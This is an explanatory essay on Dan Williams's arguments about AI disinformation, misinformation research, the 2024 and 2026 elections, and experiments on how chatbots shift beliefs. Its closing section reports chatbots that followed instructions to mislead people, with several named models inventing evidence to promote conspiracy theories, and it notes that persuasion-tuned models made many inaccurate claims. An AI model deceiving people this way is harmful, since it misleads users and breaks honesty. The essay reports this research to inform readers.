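# Dan Williams's Conspicuous Cognition on AI persuasion, chatbots and public knowledge

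## Dan Williams and his account of why people hold false beliefs

Dan Williams is a philosopher who writes Conspicuous Cognition, a Substack newsletter about belief, media and politics. Since early 2024 he has often written there about artificial intelligence and public knowledge, and he disagrees with most commentary on the subject. He argues that people greatly overstate the threat of AI disinformation to Western democracies. He also argues that large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce replies to prompts, may move public opinion toward expert views as more people consult them through chatbots. Both arguments rest on his older theory of how people come to hold false beliefs.

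The University of Sussex lists Williams as Assistant Professor of Philosophy. He is also an Associate Fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, according to the notice of a talk he gave in May 2026, Network Science Institute's *The Focus on Misinformation in Science and Society* (2026). He took his doctorate at Cambridge in 2018, and his academic work develops the idea that much apparent irrationality is strategic because it helps people reach social goals that conflict with the truth. He and the philosopher Henry Shevlin host AI Sessions, a podcast series that began in the newsletter in September 2025.

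His main pieces on AI and the information environment are these:

- Early 2024: Williams (2024), in *AI-based disinformation is probably not a major threat to democracy*, gave four reasons for scepticism. He reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 25 February.
- Probably autumn 2024: Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, a long podcast interview. It is undated, but Williams speaks in it of the British riots of that summer as recent.
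- 7 October 2025: Williams (2025), in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, set out the view of social media against which he later defined chatbots.
- 23 January 2026: an AI Sessions episode with Sacha Altay, a researcher on misinformation. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Conspicuous Cognition Podcast* reproduces the transcript.
- 3 March 2026: "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", the essay to which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising", his term for shifting influence over opinion toward experts.

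### Why people reject most of what they hear

Williams thinks people who read a political lie usually don't believe it, contrary to the familiar account in which they believe the lie and then vote or act on it. In *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding*, Williams (2022) points out that humans depend on one another for nearly everything they know, which leaves them open to deception. Ancestors who could not guard against liars would have lost out to more suspicious ones. The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and their colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental capacities that let people check a claim and its source before accepting it. Williams's main source of evidence that these capacities work is Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday*.

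Williams told Hear This Idea that people by default reject claims that don't fit what they already believe. A speaker can overcome this by giving an argument the listener finds convincing, or by being someone the listener has positive reason to trust. That trust depends on whether the listener judges, not necessarily consciously, that the speaker is likely to know about the particular topic and wants the same thing as the listener on that occasion. Williams considers his mother extraordinarily trustworthy, but he would not believe her in a poker game. Listeners who later learn that a claim was false drop it and trust the speaker less, so a propagandist needs a reputation for being trustworthy as well as a message.

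Altay offered some experimental support in the January 2026 episode. When researchers ask people how far Paris is from London and then show them another participant's guess, people stay too close to their own first guess, even with no reason to think it is better. Altay said the consensus in research on social learning is that people give too little weight to information from others. The finding is useful evidence against claims of mass gullibility, although a stranger's guess about a distance is very different from a claim by a favourite broadcaster.

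People can still be persuaded. Williams cites experiments by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, who wrote *Persuasion in Parallel*, and by Ben Tappin and others, in which people who read arguments for a position moved a little toward it. The effects tended to fade. Williams reports that Coppock's experiments found no "backfire effect", in which an opposing argument entrenches the view it attacks. He concludes that people overestimate the power of a bizarre claim glimpsed online and underestimate that of patient argument from a trusted source.

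However, vigilance also leads people with mistaken beliefs to reject accurate corrections, because people test new claims against what they already believe. Someone may also reason well and still be wrong because they saw a misleading selection of the evidence or trusted the wrong people. Williams therefore rejects the assumption that citizens would be well informed if only nobody lied to them, calling it "completely wrong" in a reply to readers of his 2024 essay.

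### The market for rationalisations

In Nautilus' *What Is Misinformation Doing to Us?* (2022), Williams argues that so much biased and low-quality political material finds an audience because people exercise this vigilance only when they want accurate beliefs, and often they want something else. A pedestrian who is wrong about the traffic may die, but a voter who is wrong about the opposing party loses almost nothing, because one person can do so little about national politics either way. The belief may also comfort the voter or mark them as a loyal member of a group. Economists use the term "belief-based utility" for this kind of value, which a belief has apart from its truth.

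People cannot simply choose a belief for its benefits. No sum of money would make someone believe that the moon is made of cheese. Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, calls this limit the rationalisation constraint. People can bring themselves to believe what they want only if they find reasons that seem to show it is true. Psychologists had mostly studied how individuals do this alone, by searching selectively for evidence or by holding unwelcome evidence to a higher standard. Williams adds that when many people want the same belief, others will produce the reasons for them, much as a few people grow the food that everybody eats.

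A committed Democrat in the United States may want to believe that Republican politicians are corrupt. She needs evidence, and collecting it herself would take time. Thousands of other readers want the same evidence, so a newspaper can profit by collecting it for all of them. It can do this without inventing anything, by reporting each Republican scandal at length and giving less room to Democratic ones. The researchers Riccardo Puglisi and James Snyder found this pattern in newspapers with Democratic audiences, and the reverse in papers with Republican audiences. The reader pays for a subscription or gives the paper attention that it sells to advertisers. She may also reward a columnist with admiration, which Williams treats as a currency and which helps to explain why so many people produce political commentary for no money. If the paper disappoints her, she can switch to a competitor.

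Neither the reader nor the newspaper needs to see this exchange as a trade. The reader believes she is staying informed, and the newspaper presents itself as impartial. It has to, because a justification that looked made to order would be worthless to her.

The same requirement limits outright fabrication. A story that the audience recognises as false cannot justify anything, so fabricated stories appeal most to people who already distrust whoever would expose them. Williams gives the example of Rush Limbaugh, the American conservative radio host, who told listeners that government, academia, science and the media were the "Four Corners of Deceit". On this model, people mostly seek out political falsehoods, and others supply them in response. Williams thinks this supply can still do harm, because one-sided material can entrench or radicalise the people who want it, and some of it reaches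 people who were not looking for it.

A serious objection to this account draws on earlier work by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. Choosing sources one agrees with may be rational. A reader with good reason to think the planet is warming should doubt the competence of a newspaper that denies it. Partisans might then be sincerely seeking the truth, without wanting rationalisations, and trust different outlets because they start from different beliefs.

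Williams accepts that some selective reading has this innocent explanation, but offers evidence that it cannot explain all of it. In one study, partisans were willing to pay to avoid the other side's arguments, which a person interested only in accuracy would have little reason to do, though they may just have found the arguments tedious or insulting. He also points to Republican voters, who largely accepted their party's reversals on trade and foreign policy under Donald Trump while right-wing media kept supplying reasons to fear the Democrats. He infers that these voters wanted to defend their loyalty to the party rather than any particular opinions. But voters who know little about trade and trust their party's leaders would also follow them, so the episode fits the innocent explanation nearly as well. His remaining evidence comes from fact-checking experiments in which partisans accepted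 that a claim favourable to their side was false but did not support their party any less. This suggests that the claim was never a real reason for their support, although a voter with twenty reasons for supporting a party can rationally keep supporting it after losing one.

Together these findings make it likely that a demand for rationalisations exists, but they do not show how large it is compared with ordinary misplaced trust. Williams describes the paper as speculative. The proportion matters a great deal for what chatbots might do, because people who have trusted the wrong source can benefit from a better one, whereas anyone who wants justifications can ask a chatbot to write them.

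### How much misinformation there is

Researchers commonly use "misinformation" for false or misleading content, regardless of intent, and "disinformation" for misinformation spread by someone who knows it is misleading. Experts surveyed for a World Economic Forum report on global risks ranked the two together as the gravest threat of the following two years, ahead of war and economic collapse. Williams responds with a dilemma about what "misinformation" covers.

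Misinformation is rare if the term covers only clear fabrications, such as the invented story that the Pope had endorsed Trump for president. Altay told Williams and Shevlin that it makes up roughly 1 to 5% of the news that people in Western democracies encounter. Researchers have reached figures in that range by counting stories that fact-checkers have judged false or misleading, and by rating the reliability of outlets, sometimes thousands, and counting everything the unreliable ones publish. The first method misses whatever fact-checkers never examine, while the second misses the occasional errors of trusted outlets with huge audiences, which Altay considers the bigger problem. Misinformation is also concentrated among a small group of very active users who already hold strong views.

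Fake news may not have a small effect even when its share is low, and Williams concedes that it played a part in the British riots of 2024. But he sees no way that it ranks above nuclear war as a threat.

If "misinformation" also covers accurate reports that mislead through selection, framing or missing context, it is everywhere, including in the most respected newspapers and, Williams adds, in the social sciences. He told Hear This Idea that worrying about misinformation then means worrying about human error in general, which is a serious but ancient problem, and that this doesn't help rank the dangers of the next two years. Altay was less sure that a broader definition would make misinformation a larger share of the total. It would bring in more misleading material but also far more of every other kind, so he thought the proportion might stay about the same, though he called this an empirical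 question.

Shevlin argued for a category between lying and the partiality that every human account has. Much anti-vaccine content, he noted, consists of true reports of rare deaths, repeated so regularly that audiences overestimate the danger. An outlet that does this knowingly would fall into that category. Williams asked in reply who would decide which patterns count. American media heavily cover police killings of unarmed black citizens, and somebody could argue by the same reasoning that this coverage misleads the public about how common such killings are. Williams thinks disputes about which facts deserve attention belong to democratic politics, and that researchers who settle them by classification lend scientific authority to political judgements.

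That is a good reason for caution about who applies the label, but it does not answer Shevlin's point that selective reporting misleads people. Williams can hardly deny that point, because the market for rationalisations he describes mostly supplies accurate facts, selectively arranged. On his theory, then, the 1 to 5% figure is a reason not to panic over fake news, but it is very weak evidence of how well informed the public is.

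### Social media without gatekeepers

In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, Williams proposes that social media matters chiefly as a democratising technology. Many commentators instead blame it for the state of public opinion, arguing that algorithms built to hold attention amplify sensational and divisive posts, which turn large numbers of people against liberal democracy. Williams grants that the platforms reward low-quality discourse. But if people are hard to persuade and tend to seek out what they already favour, algorithms cannot be the main cause of this shift.

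He means that social media spreads the power to shape public debate. The printing press, radio and television enlarged the audience for information, but wealthy and well-connected people still produced most of it. Editors and broadcasters decided who could speak, and they kept out many popular views. The internet removed that barrier. Conspiracy theories about Jews, talk of demons and open bigotry now circulate widely on platforms with relaxed moderation, and figures such as Tucker Carlson and Andrew Tate have become stars there. Williams argues that social media revealed these views and made them normal to express, which helped right-wing populists far more than any manipulation did.

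Williams thinks the gatekeepers have their own prejudices and interests, and that populists have a point when they complain of progressive bias in established media. But he also thinks editors imposed basic professional standards. In his view, politics is remote and complicated, most people have little incentive to get it right, and many follow it like sports fans.

If social media platforms were converting people to false beliefs, those beliefs should have become more common as the platforms grew. Williams argues that platforms mainly let people express beliefs they already held, which would make those people louder and better organised without necessarily adding many to their number. He reported in 2022 that conspiracy theorising did not seem to have increased in recent years, which favours his account. But the two effects are harder to separate than he suggests. A person who discovers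 that millions share a private suspicion may hold it more firmly, and someone who had never considered it may begin to take it seriously once it seems normal.

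## Why he expected AI disinformation to have little effect on elections

Williams published his essay on AI disinformation in early 2024, a year of major elections. The World Economic Forum had just released the survey that ranked misinformation and disinformation first among short-term risks, and a post on its website attributed much of the concern to AI. Williams listed four recurring fears. Deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings that AI has made or altered, might fool voters or lead them to distrust every recording. Propagandists might also use AI to write unusually persuasive arguments for false claims, to run automated online campaigns with bots instead of paid staff, and to tailor messages to each voter's traits, a practice known as micro-targeting.

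Williams gave four reasons for thinking that fears about AI disinformation in elections were greatly overstated, but he limited this claim to Western democracies. He drew partly on *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), whose evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media and could not rule out greater harm elsewhere.

### The four arguments of the 2024 essay

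Williams first argued that online disinformation is not the root of the problems people blame on it, such as support for right-wing populists and rejection of public health advice. He said that people on average see little of it, that its audience is small and already committed, and that he saw no systematic evidence that false beliefs had become more common. If disinformation did little to cause these problems, there is less reason to fear that AI will make them much worse by producing more of it. The argument is weakest where it infers the future from the past, and Williams acknowledged that mistaken alarm after 2016 does not prove that alarm about AI is mistaken too. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum added that people may have learned to resist familiar kinds of misleading material but be less prepared for a new kind.

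Another reader there doubted that exposure is so low, because people seemed to get news from social media about two-thirds as much as from news websites and apps. Williams replied that people greatly overestimate how much the public relies on social media for information. Altay later supported this view in a January 2026 podcast episode, reproduced by My Podcast Data, saying that political and civic content makes up less than 3% of what people see on Facebook. He also said that researchers who recorded what appeared on participants' phones during the last US presidential election found that participants saw content about Donald Trump for less than three seconds a day. These are averages, and Altay accepted that a small minority sees far more. The reader's comparison is weak evidence about disinformation, because news on social media includes BBC reports as well as posts from unknown accounts.

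Williams had much better evidence for his next argument, that political persuasion is extremely hard. People check what they hear and choose most of their own media, and a new belief often fades or doesn't change their vote. He described a woman who told him that experts were worried about AI and that year's elections. When he asked whether she feared that AI would trick her into voting for the Conservatives, a party she hated, she conceded the point. The story is less reassuring about undecided voters, whom campaigns most want to reach.

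*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects experiments that support the general claim. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. Other researchers removed political ads from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on their political knowledge, turnout or opinion of the candidates.

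However, a tiny effect can decide a close election. If the winner leads by half a percentage point, one voter in 400 switching sides would erase the lead. AI might also do harm without changing any votes, for example by convincing committed Republicans that Democrats had stolen an election. Williams answered "Maybe" to both possibilities, but he thought persuasion was still harder than they imply. He referred readers to his remaining two arguments.

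One reason Williams gave is that media markets are highly competitive and driven by demand. Most posts get almost no attention. He noted that the median YouTube video has forty views and no likes or comments. A propagandist using AI would therefore have to win an audience from established outlets, which have built up trust over years and have a strong incentive to expose a competitor's fabrications. Williams conceded that this would not sway people who already distrust those outlets, but he thought such people already had plenty of anti-establishment material to choose from.

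This argument works best for sources that people deliberately seek out. One forum reader objected that people who say they "saw something on Facebook" are not choosing information by the source's reputation. A campaign with enough money can also pay to reach an audience that someone else has built.

Finally, Williams argued that the establishment would have stronger AI than its opponents. He used "the establishment" to mean governments, mainstream media, large companies and other institutions that broadly share the expert consensus. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 would readily argue for vaccines, but users found it very hard to make it argue against them. He concluded that the establishment could do anything with AI that anti-establishment propagandists could, and do it better.

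This argument is the least convincing of the four. The reader who had raised social media expected the establishment's advantage to be slight, and doubted that propaganda for one side cancels out propaganda for the other. People who see only material that suits them may never see the other side's propaganda. Williams replied that he considered establishment dominance itself a danger, and that he meant to correct the assumption that AI helps only disinformation campaigns. His reply did not address the doubt about whether opposing propaganda cancels out.

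Williams himself put an opposing case to Altay in 2026. He suggested that people who spread misinformed views often lack the skill to argue well, so AI might help them more than it helps their opponents. Altay replied that well-meaning institutions have more money and public trust, though they need to use the technology. Williams gave the example of Holocaust deniers, who could use AI to rationalise their view, while historians already have overwhelming evidence and good arguments. The conversation moved on before Altay responded. The original argument also relies on the assumption that governments side with experts. A governing party that rejects the expert consensus could use an establishment's resources to spread counter-establishment claims.

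The same forum reader complained that the essay offered no quantities, so it was hard to know how much each argument should change anyone's view. Williams called this a fair point about a blog post he had written as a hobby, but said that a vast amount of alarmist writing had the same fault and cited less research. He was right to object to the double standard. But while the essay gives reasons to expect a smaller effect than many commentators feared, it doesn't show whether that effect would be modest or negligible.

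### Quantity, quality and the liar's dividend

Altay made most of the sceptical case in the January 2026 episode, while Williams asked questions and Shevlin pressed him. Altay argued that people will not consume more misinformation just because AI produces more of it, just as a shop that stocks more umbrellas does not sell more unless it rains. Making things up was already easy, since a politician can simply state a falsehood with confidence.

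Shevlin suggested that AI could still quickly flood a small niche with content. A British anti-radicalisation game had featured Amelia, a purple-haired anti-immigration activist, and opponents of immigration responded with many AI-made images and videos that made her look admirable. Shevlin thought the meme would have faded much sooner without AI. Altay answered that most memes are only an image with some altered text. The case fits Williams's view that demand comes first, but it suggests that faster production can matter when public interest would otherwise pass quickly.

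Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that, because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before misinformation outweighed it. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will swamp the news as a whole. It is less relevant to a single fake released just before a vote, which could do damage even as a tiny share of what people see.

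Many people worry more about quality, because they may no longer be able to tell a fake video from a real one. Altay said that "cheapfakes", simple manipulations such as giving a real photograph the wrong date or place, are more popular than deepfakes because anyone can make them. He also argued people judge a recording largely by who shares it. If an unknown account posted a video of President Macron declaring war, viewers would wait for the French news media to confirm it. In his view, societies coped with doctored photographs through social norms and reputation, and could cope with deepfakes the same way.

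Shevlin replied that technology can also weaken norms. File-sharing had made music piracy seem normal to his generation, and the White House had recently shared a manipulated image of a protester. Altay expected the public to become less forgiving of such behaviour, but called this a prediction and himself an optimist. His argument depends on trusted sources refusing to share fakes, so it hardly applies to people who trust a source that shares them.

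Williams thought it unsophisticated to worry that deepfakes would persuade large numbers of people, and asked Altay instead about the "liar's dividend", the advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing a real recording as a fake. Altay answered that this depends mainly on how willing politicians are to lie. He doubted that the excuse works well and expected politicians who tried it to lose credibility, but said it was too early to know. The tactic is older than current AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite Trump, who was reported in 2017 to have questioned the "Access Hollywood" tape, and they mention limited evidence that such denials can help politicians.

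During the 2024 US campaign, people claimed online that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake because the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank, explains that the plane was at an angle to the crowd, and that thousands of people had seen the crowd for themselves. A private conversation has no such witnesses, so people are more likely to believe a false claim that a recording of it is fake.

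Deepfakes may also increase general distrust. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which participants who saw deepfakes found all types of media less credible, even after researchers told them the content was fake. Simon and Altay think people may respond by relying more on sources they already trust, which would protect established outlets and make people less likely to believe an unknown witness.

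### The 2024 elections

Simon and Altay looked back at the elections of 2023 and 2024 and concluded that AI had mattered much less than many people had predicted. They gathered figures and judgements that others had published, including academic studies, news reports, work by the Alan Turing Institute in London, and counts from fact-checkers and from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. These are some of the figures:

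| Place | Material examined | AI-made content |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than 24 messages, about 1% |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes in the general election | 16 cases |
| European Union and France | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes in their elections | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% deepfakes |
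| United States | Examples of election misinformation from the News Literacy Project, an education group | About 6% |
| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | Less than 1% |

Politicians also used AI openly. Both main candidates in Argentina used it to flatter themselves or mock their opponent in memes, and Indian campaigns used it to translate material into the country's many languages.

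The figures agree across very different places, so it is unlikely that deepfakes dominated these campaigns. However, they can include only content that somebody recognised as AI-made, so they would miss the most convincing fakes. They also count items and cases, not how many people saw each one or what those people did afterwards.

Altay told Williams that the exercise was not especially reliable and was "not like a systematic review", which uses a fixed method to search for all the relevant evidence. He and Simon were also partly assessing their own prediction, since they had published their sceptical forecast with Mercier in 2023. The security expert Bruce Schneier reached a similar view. According to *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024), he said that deepfakes did not seem to have decided any election he and his co-author Nathan Sanders knew of.

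Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio clip that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay say that deep social divisions, distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling probably explain both the result and the clip's popularity. They may well be right, but it is hard to judge the clip's effect because nobody can observe the same election without it.

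Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters in huge numbers, it would have left traces such as large gaps between polls and results. They say the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but leaves room for subtle ones. That is reasonable, because ordinary polling error could hide a shift of half a point, enough to change a close result. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that the feared catastrophe did not happen in 2024, but warn against mistaking this for stability.

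### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, a short summary of an article from the journalism institute Poynter. Deck also reports that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. The multiple is so large partly because the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had detected less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024.

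The group's earlier counts show how quickly the total grew. In late May, Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put it at $19.7 million or more, equal to about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent by then on ads in congressional and gubernatorial races. By early September the total had reached almost $80 million, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The researchers find these ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for AI visuals, and they describe their totals as undercounts.

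Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the 220 AI videos the group had found by 11 October did not disclose that they used AI. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, attribute the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws. Many of the undisclosed ads may have misled nobody, because the count includes ads that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake. Others were much more serious, such as an ad from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for a Texas Senate seat, in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a fabricated monologue on God and gender.

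Campaigns paid the $187 million to show people these ads, so the figure doesn't measure whether the ads changed anyone's vote. Campaigns might also have spent much of the money on conventional ads if AI had not existed. The earlier advertising experiments suggest that the effect on votes was probably small, although they were not designed to test invented footage of an opponent.

In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral impact was yet to be seen. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that an ad's false content might influence voters even when they recognise that AI made it. He also feared that some voters would stop believing anything. Testing his expectations would require an experiment that showed some voters an AI ad and comparable voters a conventional ad with the same message.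 Election results alone cannot provide that comparison, especially if opposing campaigns' ads partly offset each other.

The 2026 midterms weaken some of the reasons for expecting little effect. Simon and Altay argued that AI had limited influence in 2024 partly because campaigns seldom used it to persuade, but campaigns did so much more often in 2026. Parties can buy an audience, so they do not face the competition for attention that Williams described. Some of the fabricated footage also came from candidates whom many voters already trusted, which makes Altay's appeal to trusted sources less reassuring. The sceptical forecast now depends mainly on how hard it is to change a vote.

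## What the experiments on chatbot persuasion show

When Williams argued that political persuasion is extremely hard, most of the evidence came from advertising, campaigning and news. Unlike an advert, a chatbot can ask people why they hold a view and answer their reasons one at a time. Researchers have now tested this on tens of thousands of people and found larger effects than one would expect from the earlier evidence.

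### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans in online surveys to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized each answer in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers dropped anyone whose rating was below 50. They then gave the model each person's reasons and rating and told it to persuade the person that the theory was unsupported. A control group talked to the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better pets. Conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

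In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory with the model than in the control group. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. Both differences were about a fifth of the starting level. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, against 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months, and the effect had not faded. The effect was weaker, at about six points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

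*Science*, which published the study, attached an expression of concern to it in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. They reported that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September 2026 they added corrected files to their public archive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Data from*. The corrections reduce the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044 and leave the fall in belief at about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments. The errors were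 embarrassing for a prize-winning paper, but the central result looks sound.

Later experiments extended this finding to other beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found the same effect for theories rooted in a very old prejudice. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers theories about the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, at a time when the facts were still coming out. The conversations reduced belief in these theories too, although the model had far less evidence to draw on than it would for the moon landing.

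### Why the conversations work

The 2024 experiments could not show which part of the conversation mattered. People might have deferred to a machine they took to be neutral, or responded to its courtesy. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed the possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. They detected no difference when they warned participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or roughly halved the length of the replies. But when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, and belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9.

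A single message that addressed the participant's own reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. People who trusted AI more changed their views somewhat more, but those with low trust still moved by about 11 points. These comparisons could detect only large differences, so courtesy or trust may matter more than the results indicate.

Williams read the original study in much the same way. He thinks the chatbot persuaded people through evidence and argument, and that patient argument of this kind is scarce. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because no human debunker knows enough to answer whatever theory a stranger brings up.

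This fits Williams's view that a good argument can overcome epistemic vigilance, but it is harder to reconcile with his idea of a market for rationalisations. That idea implies that people who believe something because they want to will dismiss the evidence or look for new justifications afterwards. Most participants in the 2024 study apparently did neither in two months. In *Just the Facts*, the chatbot also reduced belief by about seven points among the people who reported the most agreement from friends and family, even though giving up the theory might lose them social approval. Williams could reply that people taking a private survey have no audience to impress, and that a theory about the moon landing matters less to most people than loyalty to a party. The experiments do not rule this out, but they suggest that many conspiracy believers had never heard a good answer to their reasons.

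### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Evidence can refute a conspiracy theory, but many political disagreements are about what governments ought to do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied these disagreements in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using 76,977 British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale, talked to a model that tried to move them toward a chosen side, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the conversations moved final ratings by an average of 9.4 points across the conditions.

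The researchers varied the model's size, instructions and post-training, which is the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. One post-training method used a second AI system, called a reward model, to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. The researchers also gave some models information about the participant.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
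|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.50 |
| A reward model to choose replies, in open-source models | 2.32 |
| An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

Most of these gains came with more checkable claims. Each additional claim corresponded to about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. Telling the model to reframe an issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Costello and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues found something similar when chatbots discussed real candidates in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The chatbots became much less persuasive without factual claims.

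The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Under other instructions, 78% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, but only 62% were when it was told to concentrate on information. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the effect reached 15.9 points and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to fabricate information made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

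The small effect of personal information matters for the debate about micro-targeting. Much of the fear of micro-targeting goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent and advertised its ability to target voters by personality. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models participants' own explanations of their views and, in some versions, their age, gender, ideology and party. No way of using this information added more than one point. If knowing these things helps a chatbot so little, adverts based on a guess about someone's personality probably gained little too.

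However, every chatbot in the study could already adapt to what the participant said, so the result measures only the added effect of a personal profile. The researchers also assigned participants to the models at random, so the study did not test using personal data to decide whom to approach. A campaign can use data this way, for example to find undecided voters in a close district, and this could be valuable even if everyone hears the same argument.

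### Whether persuasion reaches a ceiling

Williams expects persuasion to reach a ceiling, because the good arguments for any position eventually run out. He declines to forecast what a superintelligent AI could do. A tenfold increase in computing power increased persuasion by less than two points. This slow growth is compatible with his view, but the figures don't show a level at which it stops.

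*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test by comparing newer models with very good human persuaders. Ordinary survey participants moved people's views on British policy by 4.7 points, and the winners of a persuasion tournament moved them by 7.2. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points on topics the debaters had chosen and researched. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After that, they moved views by 9.7 points, though the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

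So if persuasion has a ceiling, the best human persuaders are well below it. The reason for the gap is more favourable to Williams, because the AI seems to have won by supplying more material in the same conversation. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, compared with about 54 for the debaters, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. There is no sign that it had found a form of persuasion unknown to people.

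The results of the two lines of research differ on how much material is enough. Halving the length of the replies about conspiracy theories did not make them less persuasive, but the AI did about four points worse under the much tighter limit in the debating experiment. One explanation is that a few decisive facts can settle whether a plot took place, while a policy question has many relevant considerations. In that case, persuasion would reach its ceiling sooner on some subjects than on others. A direct test of Williams's prediction would keep adding good arguments until opinions stopped moving, and none of these experiments does that. They also provide little evidence about systems far more capable than those tested.

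### Whether the truth has an advantage

The ceiling is reassuring only if there are fewer convincing arguments for false positions than for true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A chatbot argued for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments it was allowed to lie. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. Removing the model's safeguards made little difference, because 97% of the time the standard version already followed the instruction to mislead.

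Participants also thought the misleading chatbot's arguments were stronger, and considered it no more biased. This gives some support to Maynard's (2026) argument that chatbots may bypass epistemic vigilance. But people did not accept everything a chatbot told them, since the one in *Just the Facts* lost most of its effect when it could not use evidence and argument. They seem to have been vigilant about the quality of the reasons but not about the facts, which they could not check during the conversation.

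A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments restored an advantage for the truth. The chatbot arguing for the theories now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while the one arguing against them remained about as effective as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. In the others, it could still mislead people by selectively presenting true facts, as partisan newspapers do in Williams's account of media bias.

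The final experiment used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. Despite instructions to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a preference for accuracy into a powerful model, but most had not done this.

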